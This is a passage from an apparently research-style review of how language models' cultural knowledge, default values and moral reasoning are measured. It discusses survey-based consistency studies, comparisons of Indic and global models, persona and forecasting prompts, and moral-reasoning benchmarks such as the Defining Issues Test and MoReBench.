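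A user can also mention a country in several ways, such as saying that they are from India, asking the model to answer as an Indian, or asking it to predict what Indians would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, compared these approaches in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey. The framing had a large effect on the answers, and sometimes moved them away from the human data. But a user who mentions being Indian hasn't asked the model to adopt Indian opinion, so an unchanged answer to that user isn't necessarily an error.

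### Evidence that models are consistent

Other researchers have found models' answers to be more consistent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared models' answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions on the same topic, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. On their inconsistency scale, 0 means the same position every time, and the maximum is about 0.46 when the only positions are support and opposition. Across related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants 0.29. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so.

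The models were less consistent on controversial subjects. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. People's answers also varied more on some topics than on others. Some of this may not be real inconsistency, since a person can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, classified the replies as for or against, and found the results less consistent than those of repeated samples from human surveys. This comparison is harder on the models than Moore and colleagues' is, because averages of large samples of people are steady even when the individuals in them answer inconsistently.

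In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues argued that large models have coherent preferences. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, and found that the choices were consistent enough to calculate how much a model valued each outcome. In their results, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues repeated the country comparison with a scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed it, unequal preferences reappeared.

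These two results are compatible. A person who insists that two job candidates are equally good may still pick the same one every time they are forced to choose. GPT-4o could likewise have a slight, regular tendency that appears only when it can't decline to choose. There isn't enough evidence to call this tendency a "value", since the model gave equal valuations when it could. But the tendency could still cause harm, because some real decisions, such as ranking applicants, don't allow ties.

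Most of the wider disagreement about consistency also comes from differences in what researchers changed and how finely they measured. Moore and colleagues asked whether a model supports or opposes something, while Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its exact position on scales of up to ten points. If a model rates homosexuality 8 under one prompt and 10 under another, Moore and colleagues would call it consistent because it takes the same side both times, but its position on the cultural map changes. Moore and colleagues' large models were also steadier than many of the small ones in Nguyen and Ahmad's panel, and the cultural map relies on some of the most controversial topics. The evidence therefore supports broad descriptions, such as that models tend to be tolerant on social questions, much better than it supports a statement that one model is "closer to Finland than to Norway".

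### From answers to behaviour

People's answers to the World Values Survey are somewhat related to how they behave. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models, which may arrive at their answers differently. Survey questions also differ from what people usually ask chatbots. Someone considering divorce is more likely to ask for help with a letter to their spouse, or for advice on whether to leave, than for a rating of divorce from 1 to 10.

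The evidence from tasks closer to ordinary use is mixed. Moore and colleagues found that most models were only somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones, so a survey answer gives some indication of what a model will write on the same question. However, *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models assessing a friend's depression judged it more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. A single score for a model's attitude to mental health would not show this difference, which could affect what a bilingual user decides to do.

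In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra tested whether the actions models choose match the values they state. They asked each model how much it agreed with a value in a particular cultural and social setting, then had it choose between actions that expressed or contradicted that value. The actions often failed to match the stated values, and the size of the gap varied between models and situations. Choosing an action from a written list is still a kind of questionnaire, so the study shows that two sorts of answer can disagree, but not how a model behaves when it is working for someone.

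For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic researchers used a Claude model to label the values that Claude's replies stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of real, anonymised conversations. They sorted these into a list of 3,307 values. Many were practical or concerned knowledge, such as professionalism, clarity and transparency. Some depended heavily on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

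Few of these values have a counterpart among the ten items of the cultural map. Someone who knew that Claude rated divorce as justifiable could not have guessed that its marriage advice would emphasise boundaries, and that label alone doesn't show whether Claude encouraged people to stay or to leave. The labelling may also have missed assumptions that Claude models share, because one Claude model labelled the output of others. The researchers didn't give the same models a value survey, so their results can't show how well survey answers would have predicted the conversations. Testing that would require survey answers and conversations from the same model, on a subject such as divorce where its advice can be compared with its rating.

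## Knowledge and values compared in the same models

The best behavioural evidence on whether cultural knowledge and values can be separated in measurement comes from giving the same models tests of both. For one model and one country, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Default answers resemble the country's | Default answers differ from the country's |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the culture** | The two may be linked, or the model's defaults may happen to suit this country | The model has the knowledge without the stance |
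| **Doesn't know the culture** | The model has the stance without the knowledge | The two may be linked, or both may have a common cause, such as too little text from the country |

Cultural knowledge can be separated from values if a model has one without the other, provided the tests of both are reliable. GPT-4o described Jordanian opinion fairly well, but its own answers differed from those of Jordanians. Its answers were closer to those of Finns, whose opinions it described badly. Both examples concern knowledge of a culture's values. Researchers have less often compared models' values with their knowledge of customs.

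### Six Indian models and six global ones

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 12 models. Six were "Indic" models, which developers trained or fine-tuned on Indian-language text for Indian users. The other six had no particular regional audience. All except GPT-4o had 7 to 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The researchers tested practices with 46 Indian and 20 American questions from CulturalBench, and 29 Indian and 49 American stories from NormAd (their results list 42 American stories). They tested values by placing the models on the cultural map. They also compared the models' answers with public opinion on 94 GlobalOpinionQA questions that divide Indians and Americans. The table gives the results for prompts in English. The NormAd prompts named only the country, and the opinion prompts named none. Opinion similarity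 uses Durmus and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Type | CulturalBench, India | NormAd, India | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Global | 85% | 53% | – | – |
| Mistral 3.1 | Global | 81% | 61% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Sarvam-M | Indic | 79% | 35% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 | Global | 73% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Krutrim-2 | Indic | 73% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
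| Aya | Global | 68% | 47% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Nanda | Indic | 61% | 36% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 | Global | 57% | 36% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Aryabhatta | Indic | 53% | 38% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Airavata | Indic | 52% | 36% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma | Global | 50% | 48% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Gajendra | Indic | 45% | 37% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Sarvam-M is the clearest case of a model with knowledge of a culture but different views from its people. It answered 79% of the questions about Indian customs correctly, but its answers to opinion questions were closer to American ones than to Indian ones. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, it gave a probability of 98% to "very bad", which 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans chose.

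India is in the quarter of the cultural map that combines traditional and survival values, and no model was in that quarter. With default prompts, every Indic model was farther from India than the United States is, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an average American is a better proxy for Indian values than any of these models. Their opinion data don't support this, because four Indic models were more similar to Indian opinion on the 94 questions than American opinion was (0.48). With some other prompts, Sarvam-M was also closer to India on the map than the United States is, although Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built from, was closer still.

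The knowledge scores are imprecise. A model that gets 70% of 46 questions right has a margin of error of about 13 points, and one that gets half of 29 stories right has a margin of about 18. The researchers asked each CulturalBench question 120 times with the options in different orders, which reduces noise but doesn't test any more facts about India. The scores are therefore precise enough to distinguish Sarvam-M from Gajendra, but not from Krutrim-2. All 12 models did better on the American CulturalBench questions, though these may have been easier.

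The NormAd scores are also affected by how the test handles the answer "neutral", which is correct for about 30% of the stories. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that this answer depends on a rule that the prompt leaves out when it names only a country. The seven models they tested recognised an average of 47% of the neutral stories when the prompt included the rule, and 5% when it gave only the country. On the remaining stories, the models judged the behaviour well above chance from the country name alone. Scores like those in the table therefore probably understate what models know about Indian manners.

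### Why the least knowledgeable models look the most Indian

Agarwal and colleagues don't correlate knowledge with values, but the correlation can be calculated from their results. Across the 11 models with both scores, the correlation between CulturalBench accuracy on India and similarity to Indian opinion is −0.47, so the models that knew more about India tended to share fewer Indian opinions. With so few models, the estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.84 to 0.18, and leaving out Gemma alone changes the correlation to −0.83.

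The similarity score also favours models that spread their probability evenly across answers. Suppose 60% of Indians answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always gives the majority answer, yes, scores 0.51, while a model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.91. A weak model that is close to guessing can therefore score high on similarity to both Indian and American opinion. Across the 11 models, the two similarity scores have a correlation of 0.94, so the score depends mostly on something other than nationality.

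A model's lean is its similarity to Indian opinion minus its similarity to American opinion. The correlation between this lean and knowledge of India is −0.73, so models that know more about India tend to lean more towards the United States. This is poor evidence that knowledge and values are opposed, because a model that guessed at random would know little about India and would probably lean towards neither country, which could produce the same pattern. The results for Mistral 3.1 and Sarvam-M are more informative, because both models clearly know a good deal about India and still lean towards American opinion.

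The same ambiguity affects comparisons between Indic models and the global models they were built from. In all four pairs, the Indic model was more similar to Indian opinion than the global model was, but it was also more similar to American opinion. Its accuracy on Indian customs ranged from 12 points lower than the global model's to 3 points higher.

### Knowledge that appears on request

In the same project, 115 Indians wrote short texts about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote without help, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. When the topic was food or a public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. Examples included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When the researchers told the model that it was assisting an Indian user, all of its first suggestions were Indian, so it evidently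 had the knowledge but didn't use it by default. The descriptions remained generic or exotic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Essays written with the prompted model's suggestions were no closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with its ordinary suggestions.

Researchers can apply the same idea to values with a persona prompt. If a model reports a country's values when asked for them, but answers differently when the prompt names no country, its knowledge of those values differs from the stance it expresses. If the persona prompt makes no difference, the model may lack the knowledge or may not be using it. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, telling the global models to answer as an average person in India moved them about 20% closer to India on the map. The same prompt moved the Indic models only 6% closer and hardly changed their leanings on the opinion questions.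 The study provides little evidence that these small models' knowledge of many Indian customs extends to Indian values.

Larger models provide better evidence. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* measures how far each model's default answers were from those of people in 13 groups defined by country and language, and how much of that gap different prompts closed. For GPT-5.4, telling the model that the user came from the country closed 2% of the gap, asking it to answer as someone from there closed 9%, and asking it to predict what such a person would say closed 21%. GPT-5.4's predictions therefore reflected more knowledge of these countries' values than its default answers or role-play did. Prediction closed about 20% of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11% for Qwen3-235B and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

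These percentages are low partly because the researchers compared a single answer with the full range of human answers, so even a perfect forecaster would leave some gap between the two. Predictions improved most on religion and were much weaker on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and underestimated it in China.

Asseri and Asseri found a similar separation in JEV. It could produce a distinct set of answers as a Saudi, but its default answers in English were close to those it gave as an American. On a scale from its American answers (0) to its Saudi answers (1), the default answers scored 0.08.

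In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that recognise a country's manners also follow them when giving advice. They turned Cultural Atlas entries on 75 countries into 9,261 situations, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. When the prompt named the country, three open-weight models chose the documented behaviour from two options in 76% to 87% of cases, but the advice they wrote freely matched it in only 58% to 75%. When the prompt didn't name the country, the advice matched the documented behaviour 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the others. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points, so lack of knowledge explains only part of the models' tendency to default to English-speaking norms.

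Arif and colleagues also tried adding a false statement about the country's customs to the prompt. The models then chose the documented behaviour only 29% to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A user's mistake can therefore make a model's output differ from its cultural knowledge, as can the model's own defaults.

Even strong models have only rough knowledge of other societies' norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people's ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. On average, the differences between societies in the models' estimates were less than half as large as those in people's ratings.

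Answers that stay near the middle can also match a country by chance. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, 2025) had ten older models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers varied little between countries, and India had the smallest error only because its real scores are close to the 20-country average. After the researchers corrected for this, the United States was by far the best match.

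### Predicting a group or a person

A model that reports a group's values well may still misjudge an individual member. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how 1,000 World Values Survey respondents had answered 55 questions. The models predicted each person's answers first with no information about them, and then with a profile giving their age, education, occupation, continent, social status and immigration status. Accuracy was the average correlation between a model's answers and each person's. The profile raised accuracy for five of the seven models. GPT-5.1 rose from 0.584 to 0.613, and Llama-3.1-70B from 0.336 to 0.605.

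The researchers also measured how often the model's answers were closer to the median answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Suppose a group's median rating of divorce is 4 out of 10 and one member answers 9. If the model predicts 5 for her, its answer is closer to the median than hers. The rate is about 50% when people are compared with other members of their own group. With profiles, it was 81% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for Qwen2.5-72B.

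Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. But the profile contains nothing that distinguishes one middle-aged Asian graduate from another, so the sensible prediction is close to what such people typically say. A forecaster who always gave the group's median answer would have a rate of almost 100%. The high rates therefore support the view that a persona prompt draws on knowledge of a group's values. They become a problem when a developer treats the forecast as the user's own opinion. Some forecasts were also poor. With the profile, Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 69%, and its accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550.

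Replacing the profile with a conversation about careers or investments reduced GPT-5.1's rate to 32%. Zhong and colleagues regard this as better for individuality, but GPT-5.1's accuracy in these conditions (0.539 and 0.574) was lower than with no information, so its answers had moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's. The profiles named a continent instead of a country, so the results apply to country personas only by analogy. However, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries using the European Social Survey.

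### Whose values to measure

Developers who want a model to reflect a community's values must choose which human answers to use as the standard. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* addresses this choice with Re³Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants wrote principles for everyday life and responses to realistic dilemmas, and ranked the values behind each response. They did this separately for their own views and for what they thought their community expected.

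When models simulated these communities, their answers were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own views. A model might therefore accurately predict what Koreans think other Koreans expect, but not what Koreans themselves value. The simulated answers also varied less than real people's, and matched those of adults under 45 better than those of older adults.

Models treat questions about norms differently from questions about personal choices. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), their answers allowed for personal preference in 33% of questions about a personal choice and 15% of questions about a norm, a larger gap than in people's answers. Test designers therefore need to specify whether a question is about a norm or a personal choice, and use human answers to the same question.

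The Re³Culture results are also evidence against relying only on questionnaires. When two values competed in a real dilemma, a participant's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which one they would put first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities varied by subject, with conformity ranking above self-direction on law and rights but well below it on personal life choices. The prediction may be weak partly because the researchers used a language model to translate participants' own terms into Schwartz's ten values.

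Other common sources of data can be poor evidence of people's values too. In one set of conversations about values and controversies, only 11% of users' comments on why they preferred one reply mentioned its values, while 56% mentioned its helpfulness. People can also give the same answer for different reasons. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the Singaporean cared most about accuracy and the Chinese participant about social order. Asking people to rank the values behind their answers avoids some of this ambiguity, though it takes more work than a survey.

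### The missing comparison across many models

Nobody seems to have published a study that correlates cultural knowledge with values across a large number of models. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure* (2026) tests both in models trained on Arabic, Japanese and Chinese data, but correlates the scores with properties of the training text instead of with each other. Rystrøm and colleagues compared models' ability in a language with how well they matched its speakers' values. The match improved with ability in Portuguese, but not consistently in some other languages. Language ability also isn't the same as cultural knowledge. *KorNAT* (2024) covers both social values and common knowledge, so it could provide paired scores, but only for South Korea.

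*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a standard under which tests of the same construct should correlate more strongly than tests of different constructs. A suitable study could apply this standard by giving each model two tests of customs, two tests of how well it predicts a country's values, and two tests of its default stance, for several countries. If the two customs tests correlated at 0.8 with each other but at 0.2 with the stance tests, customs and stance would be separable in measurement. If all the correlations were about 0.8, the tests might be measuring the same thing. Better customs tests would probably have to come first, because Agarwal and colleagues' two tests of Indian practices correlate at only 0.55 across their 12 models.

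The researchers would also have to correct for the effect of unreliable scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If the true correlation were 0.8 and the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation would be only 0.48. Nguyen and Ahmad's results suggest that stance would often be the less reliable measure, at least in small models.

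The researchers could compare countries within each model to rule out a correlation caused only by general ability. For example, they could check whether a model that knows more about India than about Kenya also gives default answers closer to Indian opinion than to Kenyan opinion. The choice of countries would matter, because the United States is both heavily represented in training text and close to most models' default answers. Including countries that models know well but don't resemble would help to separate knowledge from resemblance.

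Testing 100 models instead of 11 would also narrow the confidence interval around a correlation of −0.47 to between about −0.61 and −0.30. That interval would be too narrow if many of the models came from the same few families, because related models are likely to have similar knowledge and defaults.

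## Tests of moral judgment and moral reasoning

A test of "moral reasoning" may measure how well a model predicts what a society condemns, which verdict the model itself gives, or how well it argues for that verdict. The case of the gambling husband illustrates the difference. Suppose a survey had found that most Indians would advise the wife to stay, and an evaluator asked three invented models about her:

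| | What would most Indians advise? | What should she do? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Stay | Leave | Gamblers never change |
| Model B | Leave | Leave | The lost savings and the risk to the children outweigh the mother's needs, which other relatives could meet |
| Model C | Leave | Stay for now | The mother and children depend on her, and the husband hasn't yet tried treatment |

Model A predicts Indian opinion correctly but reasons badly, while Models B and C get Indian opinion wrong but reason fairly well. B and C disagree about what she should do. An evaluator who recorded only the verdict could not tell A from B. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) describes this as a common flaw, in which researchers stress that models need moral reasoning but score only which answer a model picks.

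### Predicting what a society condemns

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested whether models trained mainly on English text knew how moral norms differ between countries. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In India getting a divorce is", and compared the probabilities of two opposite endings:

score = log (probability of "right" / probability of "wrong")

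If "right" had a probability of 0.02 and "wrong" 0.04, the score would be log(0.02/0.04), or about −0.69, which indicates disapproval. The researchers averaged this score over five pairs of endings and correlated the results with average answers to 19 World Values Survey questions in 55 countries.

When the prompt named a country, the correlation between the model's scores and the survey results was 0.41 for GPT-3 and 0.21 for the largest version of GPT-2 tested. When the prompt named no country, GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of 100 actions. That task was easier because the ratings covered subjects on which most people agree, such as killing. Compared with the survey, GPT-3's scores overstated the acceptability of wife-beating and political violence outside the rich West, and understated the acceptability of homosexuality and divorce within it. Its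 errors about countries were therefore not simply a projection of liberal Western views onto everyone.

Ramezani and Xu then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]". They kept some data out of training to test whether the model had learned anything general:

| Kept out of training | Correlation with survey, before | Correlation with survey, after | Correlation with English speakers' norms, after (0.80 before) |
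|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the data | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 11 countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 4 topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The model got much better at predicting other countries' norms and somewhat worse at matching those of English speakers, which Ramezani and Xu call a trade-off. In this report's terms, the training improved the model's knowledge of values but also changed its default judgments, the ones it gave when no country was mentioned. The experiment doesn't show that one change required the other, because it didn't include a comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated sentences, which might also have disturbed the default judgments.

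The result for unfamiliar countries is also less impressive than it looks. People nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce, so a model could predict a new country's answers fairly well by repeating the world average for each topic. It could not do this for new topics, where the correlation reached only 0.51.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to about 20 models, using the World Values Survey and a 2013 survey by Pew:

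| Model | Correlation with World Values Survey | Correlation with Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |

The negative figures for Llama 2 probably result from how the models were measured, since it is hard to believe that Llama 2 calls acceptable whatever people reject. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for a rating directly, but scored the Llama models by the probabilities of phrases, which can also depend on how common a phrase is. Zhong and colleagues asked a closely related Llama model to predict individuals' answers to the same survey, and it did far better than one would expect from the figure of 0.04.

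Mohammadi and colleagues also report that models found political violence, suicide and theft hardest to judge, and the death penalty and euthanasia easiest. This ranking may be partly an artefact. On their scale from −1 to 1, political violence has an average rating close to −1 in most countries, so a model that always answered 0 would be off by almost 1. Its error on euthanasia would be small, because opinion there is closer to the middle. Their answer key is also flawed, because they describe replacing missing answers with 0 before averaging, while the survey's scale runs from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. Each missing answer would therefore count as harsher than "never justifiable".

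### Verdicts in different languages

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people's moral judgments depend on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to a group, respect for authority, and purity. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) used it to test whether a model's moral judgments change with the language of the question, and whether the changes match differences between cultures.

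The researchers tested XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, along with separate models for English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. These models turn sentences into lists of numbers and don't write answers, so the researchers looked for a direction in those numbers that separated good actions, such as smiling, from bad ones, such as killing. They then scored new sentences by their position along that direction. On short phrases, XLM-R's scores correlated well with human ratings, at 0.74 to 0.86 across the five languages.

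On the questionnaire, no model reproduced the average human pattern from any country. The scores did vary between languages, but not in ways that cultural differences would explain. Many of the differences seem to come from weak command of the language, as some sentences from film subtitles illustrate:

| German | English | XLM-R score, German | XLM-R score, English | Score from the German-only model |
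|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift. | Pure poison. | 0.65 | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| Ich erwürg dich! | I'll strangle you! | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.41 |

XLM-R scored a German phrase containing *Gift* ("poison") too positively. It probably confused the word with the English "gift", since the model trained only on German scored the phrase correctly. In Czech, XLM-R gave negative scores to sentences containing the word for "generous" and very positive scores to sentences containing the word for "crowbar". An evaluator who saw only the final scores for care or purity could have mistaken such errors for German or Czech values.

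Hämmerl and colleagues also tested a version of XLM-R trained on matched translations, and its judgments agreed much more closely across languages. Such training would reduce mistakes like the one about poison, but would probably also remove any real cultural differences the model had learned. In the human data, differences between political camps within Germany, the United States and the Czech Republic seemed larger than differences between the countries, which further complicates the comparison. The models were small by today's standards, so the study is more useful as a warning about method than as evidence about current chatbots.

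Models' verdicts can also be compared with those from the Moral Machine, a 2018 online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, for example a child or an older person. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in countries such as China and Japan than in many others. If a model favoured the child less often in Chinese than in English, it might be following Chinese opinion or it might have misread the Chinese question, and comparing its answers in the two languages does not show why they differ.

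*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) is better designed to separate these explanations. It combines dilemmas that researchers wrote and labelled in English, others written and labelled in Chinese, and a set that native speakers judged in each of six languages. With judgments from each community, a researcher can test whether a model that changes its verdict in another language moves closer to the views of that language's speakers. To rule out weak comprehension, the researcher would also need factual questions about the same stories, such as who owed money to whom. If a model answered these correctly in Hindi and still gave a different verdict, misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

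### Norms drawn from film plots

Survey items and car crashes are far from everyday moral life. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) instead used Wikipedia summaries of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. GPT-4o and annotators from those countries read each plot and wrote down the social norms it suggested, such as "it is immoral to have an affair while married". Other people from the same country then rated each norm.

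GPT-4o's norms were about as accurate as the human ones, with average ratings of at least 3.8 out of 5. The human norms were clearly better only for China, by 0.2 points. But raters found GPT-4o's norms more generic, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve, since almost anyone can accept, for example, that people should be honest with their families. Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from the film's country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already contained enough clues.

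GPT-4o also rated norms, first with no country specified and then as a person from each country. Its default ratings were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. This comparison uses no ratings from real people, so it shows only that GPT-4o's default resembles its own portrayal of an American, which could be wrong.

Some of GPT-4o's portrayals of people from particular countries were caricatures. With no country named, it strongly agreed that it is bad to work all the time. When answering as a Chinese person, it mostly disagreed, whereas Chinese annotators moderately agreed. It also predicted that Iranians would strongly agree that young single men shouldn't live alone, but Iranian annotators were divided. GPT-4o could therefore write norms that people from a country accepted and still predict those people's opinions badly. The annotators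 may not be typical of their countries, though, because many lived in English-speaking countries.

### The Defining Issues Test

Psychologists tried to score people's moral reasoning separately from their verdicts long before language models existed. The best-known attempt is the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Kohlberg described six stages. People at the lowest two think about punishment and their own interests, and those at the middle two think about other people's approval and about law and order. People at the highest two, which he called post-conventional, appeal to fair agreements, rights and universal principles.

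The test works as follows:

1. The respondent reads a dilemma and chooses an action.
2. They rate 12 considerations by importance. Each represents a stage, except for a few that sound impressive but mean little.
3. They rank the four most important. A post-conventional consideration earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth.
4. The main score is the number of points earned as a percentage of the maximum, which is 10 for each dilemma.

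Suppose someone advising the gambler's wife ranks a post-conventional consideration first, such as whether a fair agreement still binds one person after the other breaks it. They rank the family's reputation second, another question of rights third and the law fourth. Their first and third choices earn 4 and 2 points, for a score of 6 out of 10, or 60%. Whether they advise her to stay or leave doesn't affect the score.

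The test isn't culturally neutral, even though it ignores the verdict. Its highest stages closely resemble the liberal tradition of Kant and social-contract theory. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scheme undervalued care for particular people, and other critics said the same of religious and communal duties. An Indian adviser could think carefully about what the wife owes her husband's mother and still get a low score, because the test would probably class family duty as conventional.

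Researchers have also given the test to language models; MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* cites a 2024 study by Khandelwal and colleagues as an example. Georg Lind's related Moral Competence Test asks respondents to rate arguments on both sides of a dilemma, and gives high scores to people who recognise a good argument even when they disagree with its conclusion. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used it to separate ChatGPT's moral judgment from its opinions. But Lind also based his ranking of arguments on Kohlberg's stages, so the objection about favouring one tradition applies to his test.

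Tests of moral reasoning also can't show which models reason well if nearly all of them get top marks. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations that 13 models gave for their moral choices. The models overwhelmingly used the language of stages 5 and 6, whatever their size or prompt, whereas most people reason at lower stages. Some models gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they had chosen. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models pick up the style of mature reasoning during alignment training, though it infers this cause from correlations.

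### Grading the argument

Newer tests break moral reasoning into parts. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a collection of dilemmas from psychology studies and social media in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Annotators recorded what they would do, the ethical principle behind their choice, the factors that influenced it and the likely consequences. They also described their moral and cultural background. Models had to predict the action, identify the principle and the factors, and write the consequences.

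UniMoral is more informative than a test of verdicts alone, but most of its answer key still consists of what annotators did or thought. A model that correctly names the factors behind a Russian annotator's choice has explained that person's reasoning, but hasn't necessarily reasoned well itself. UniMoral therefore tests whether models can predict people's reasons as well as their verdicts, which makes it closer to a test of knowledge of values than its name suggests.

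*MoReBench* (2025) grades the model's own argument. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, some of which cast the model as an adviser and others as an agent that must act. Each criterion is weighted from −3 (seriously damaging to an answer) to +3 (essential). In the gambler's case, one criterion might be that the answer considers who would care for the mother, and another that it recommends nothing illegal. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100.

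The researchers tested whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one side and another group wrote good arguments for the other. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which did not differ significantly. This is direct evidence that evaluators can grade reasoning without deciding in advance which conclusion is right, at least among philosophers with similar training. The scores also give context for the models' results, since even good arguments by experts scored far below 1.

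*MoReBench* reports that models' scores in mathematics, coding and science don't predict their scores in moral reasoning. Its overall picture of models was rather pessimistic. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test had underestimated them. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models had written an ordinary analysis and lost marks for whatever they left out. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task of writing criteria, and counted how much of the human lists the models' lists contained:

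| Model | Score for ordinary analysis | Share of human criteria in model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 54.1 | 85.7 |

They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should suit most good answers instead of one line of argument. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score of 13 models on ordinary analysis rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

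Low scores on the original test are therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, but the new results don't establish that models reason well. Counting how many points made by humans appear in a list rewards long lists, and someone can list every relevant consideration without knowing how to weigh them. The rewritten test also barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0, against 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Either basic moral analysis is easy for all the models or the revised criteria are too lenient. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it.

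### Picking out what matters

Written dilemmas often make the task easier by leaving out unimportant details. A real wife asking for advice might mention the gambling debts partway through a long message about a cousin's wedding and a broken refrigerator. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations may not test the reasoning models need in real use, because they mainly check whether models match human judgments.

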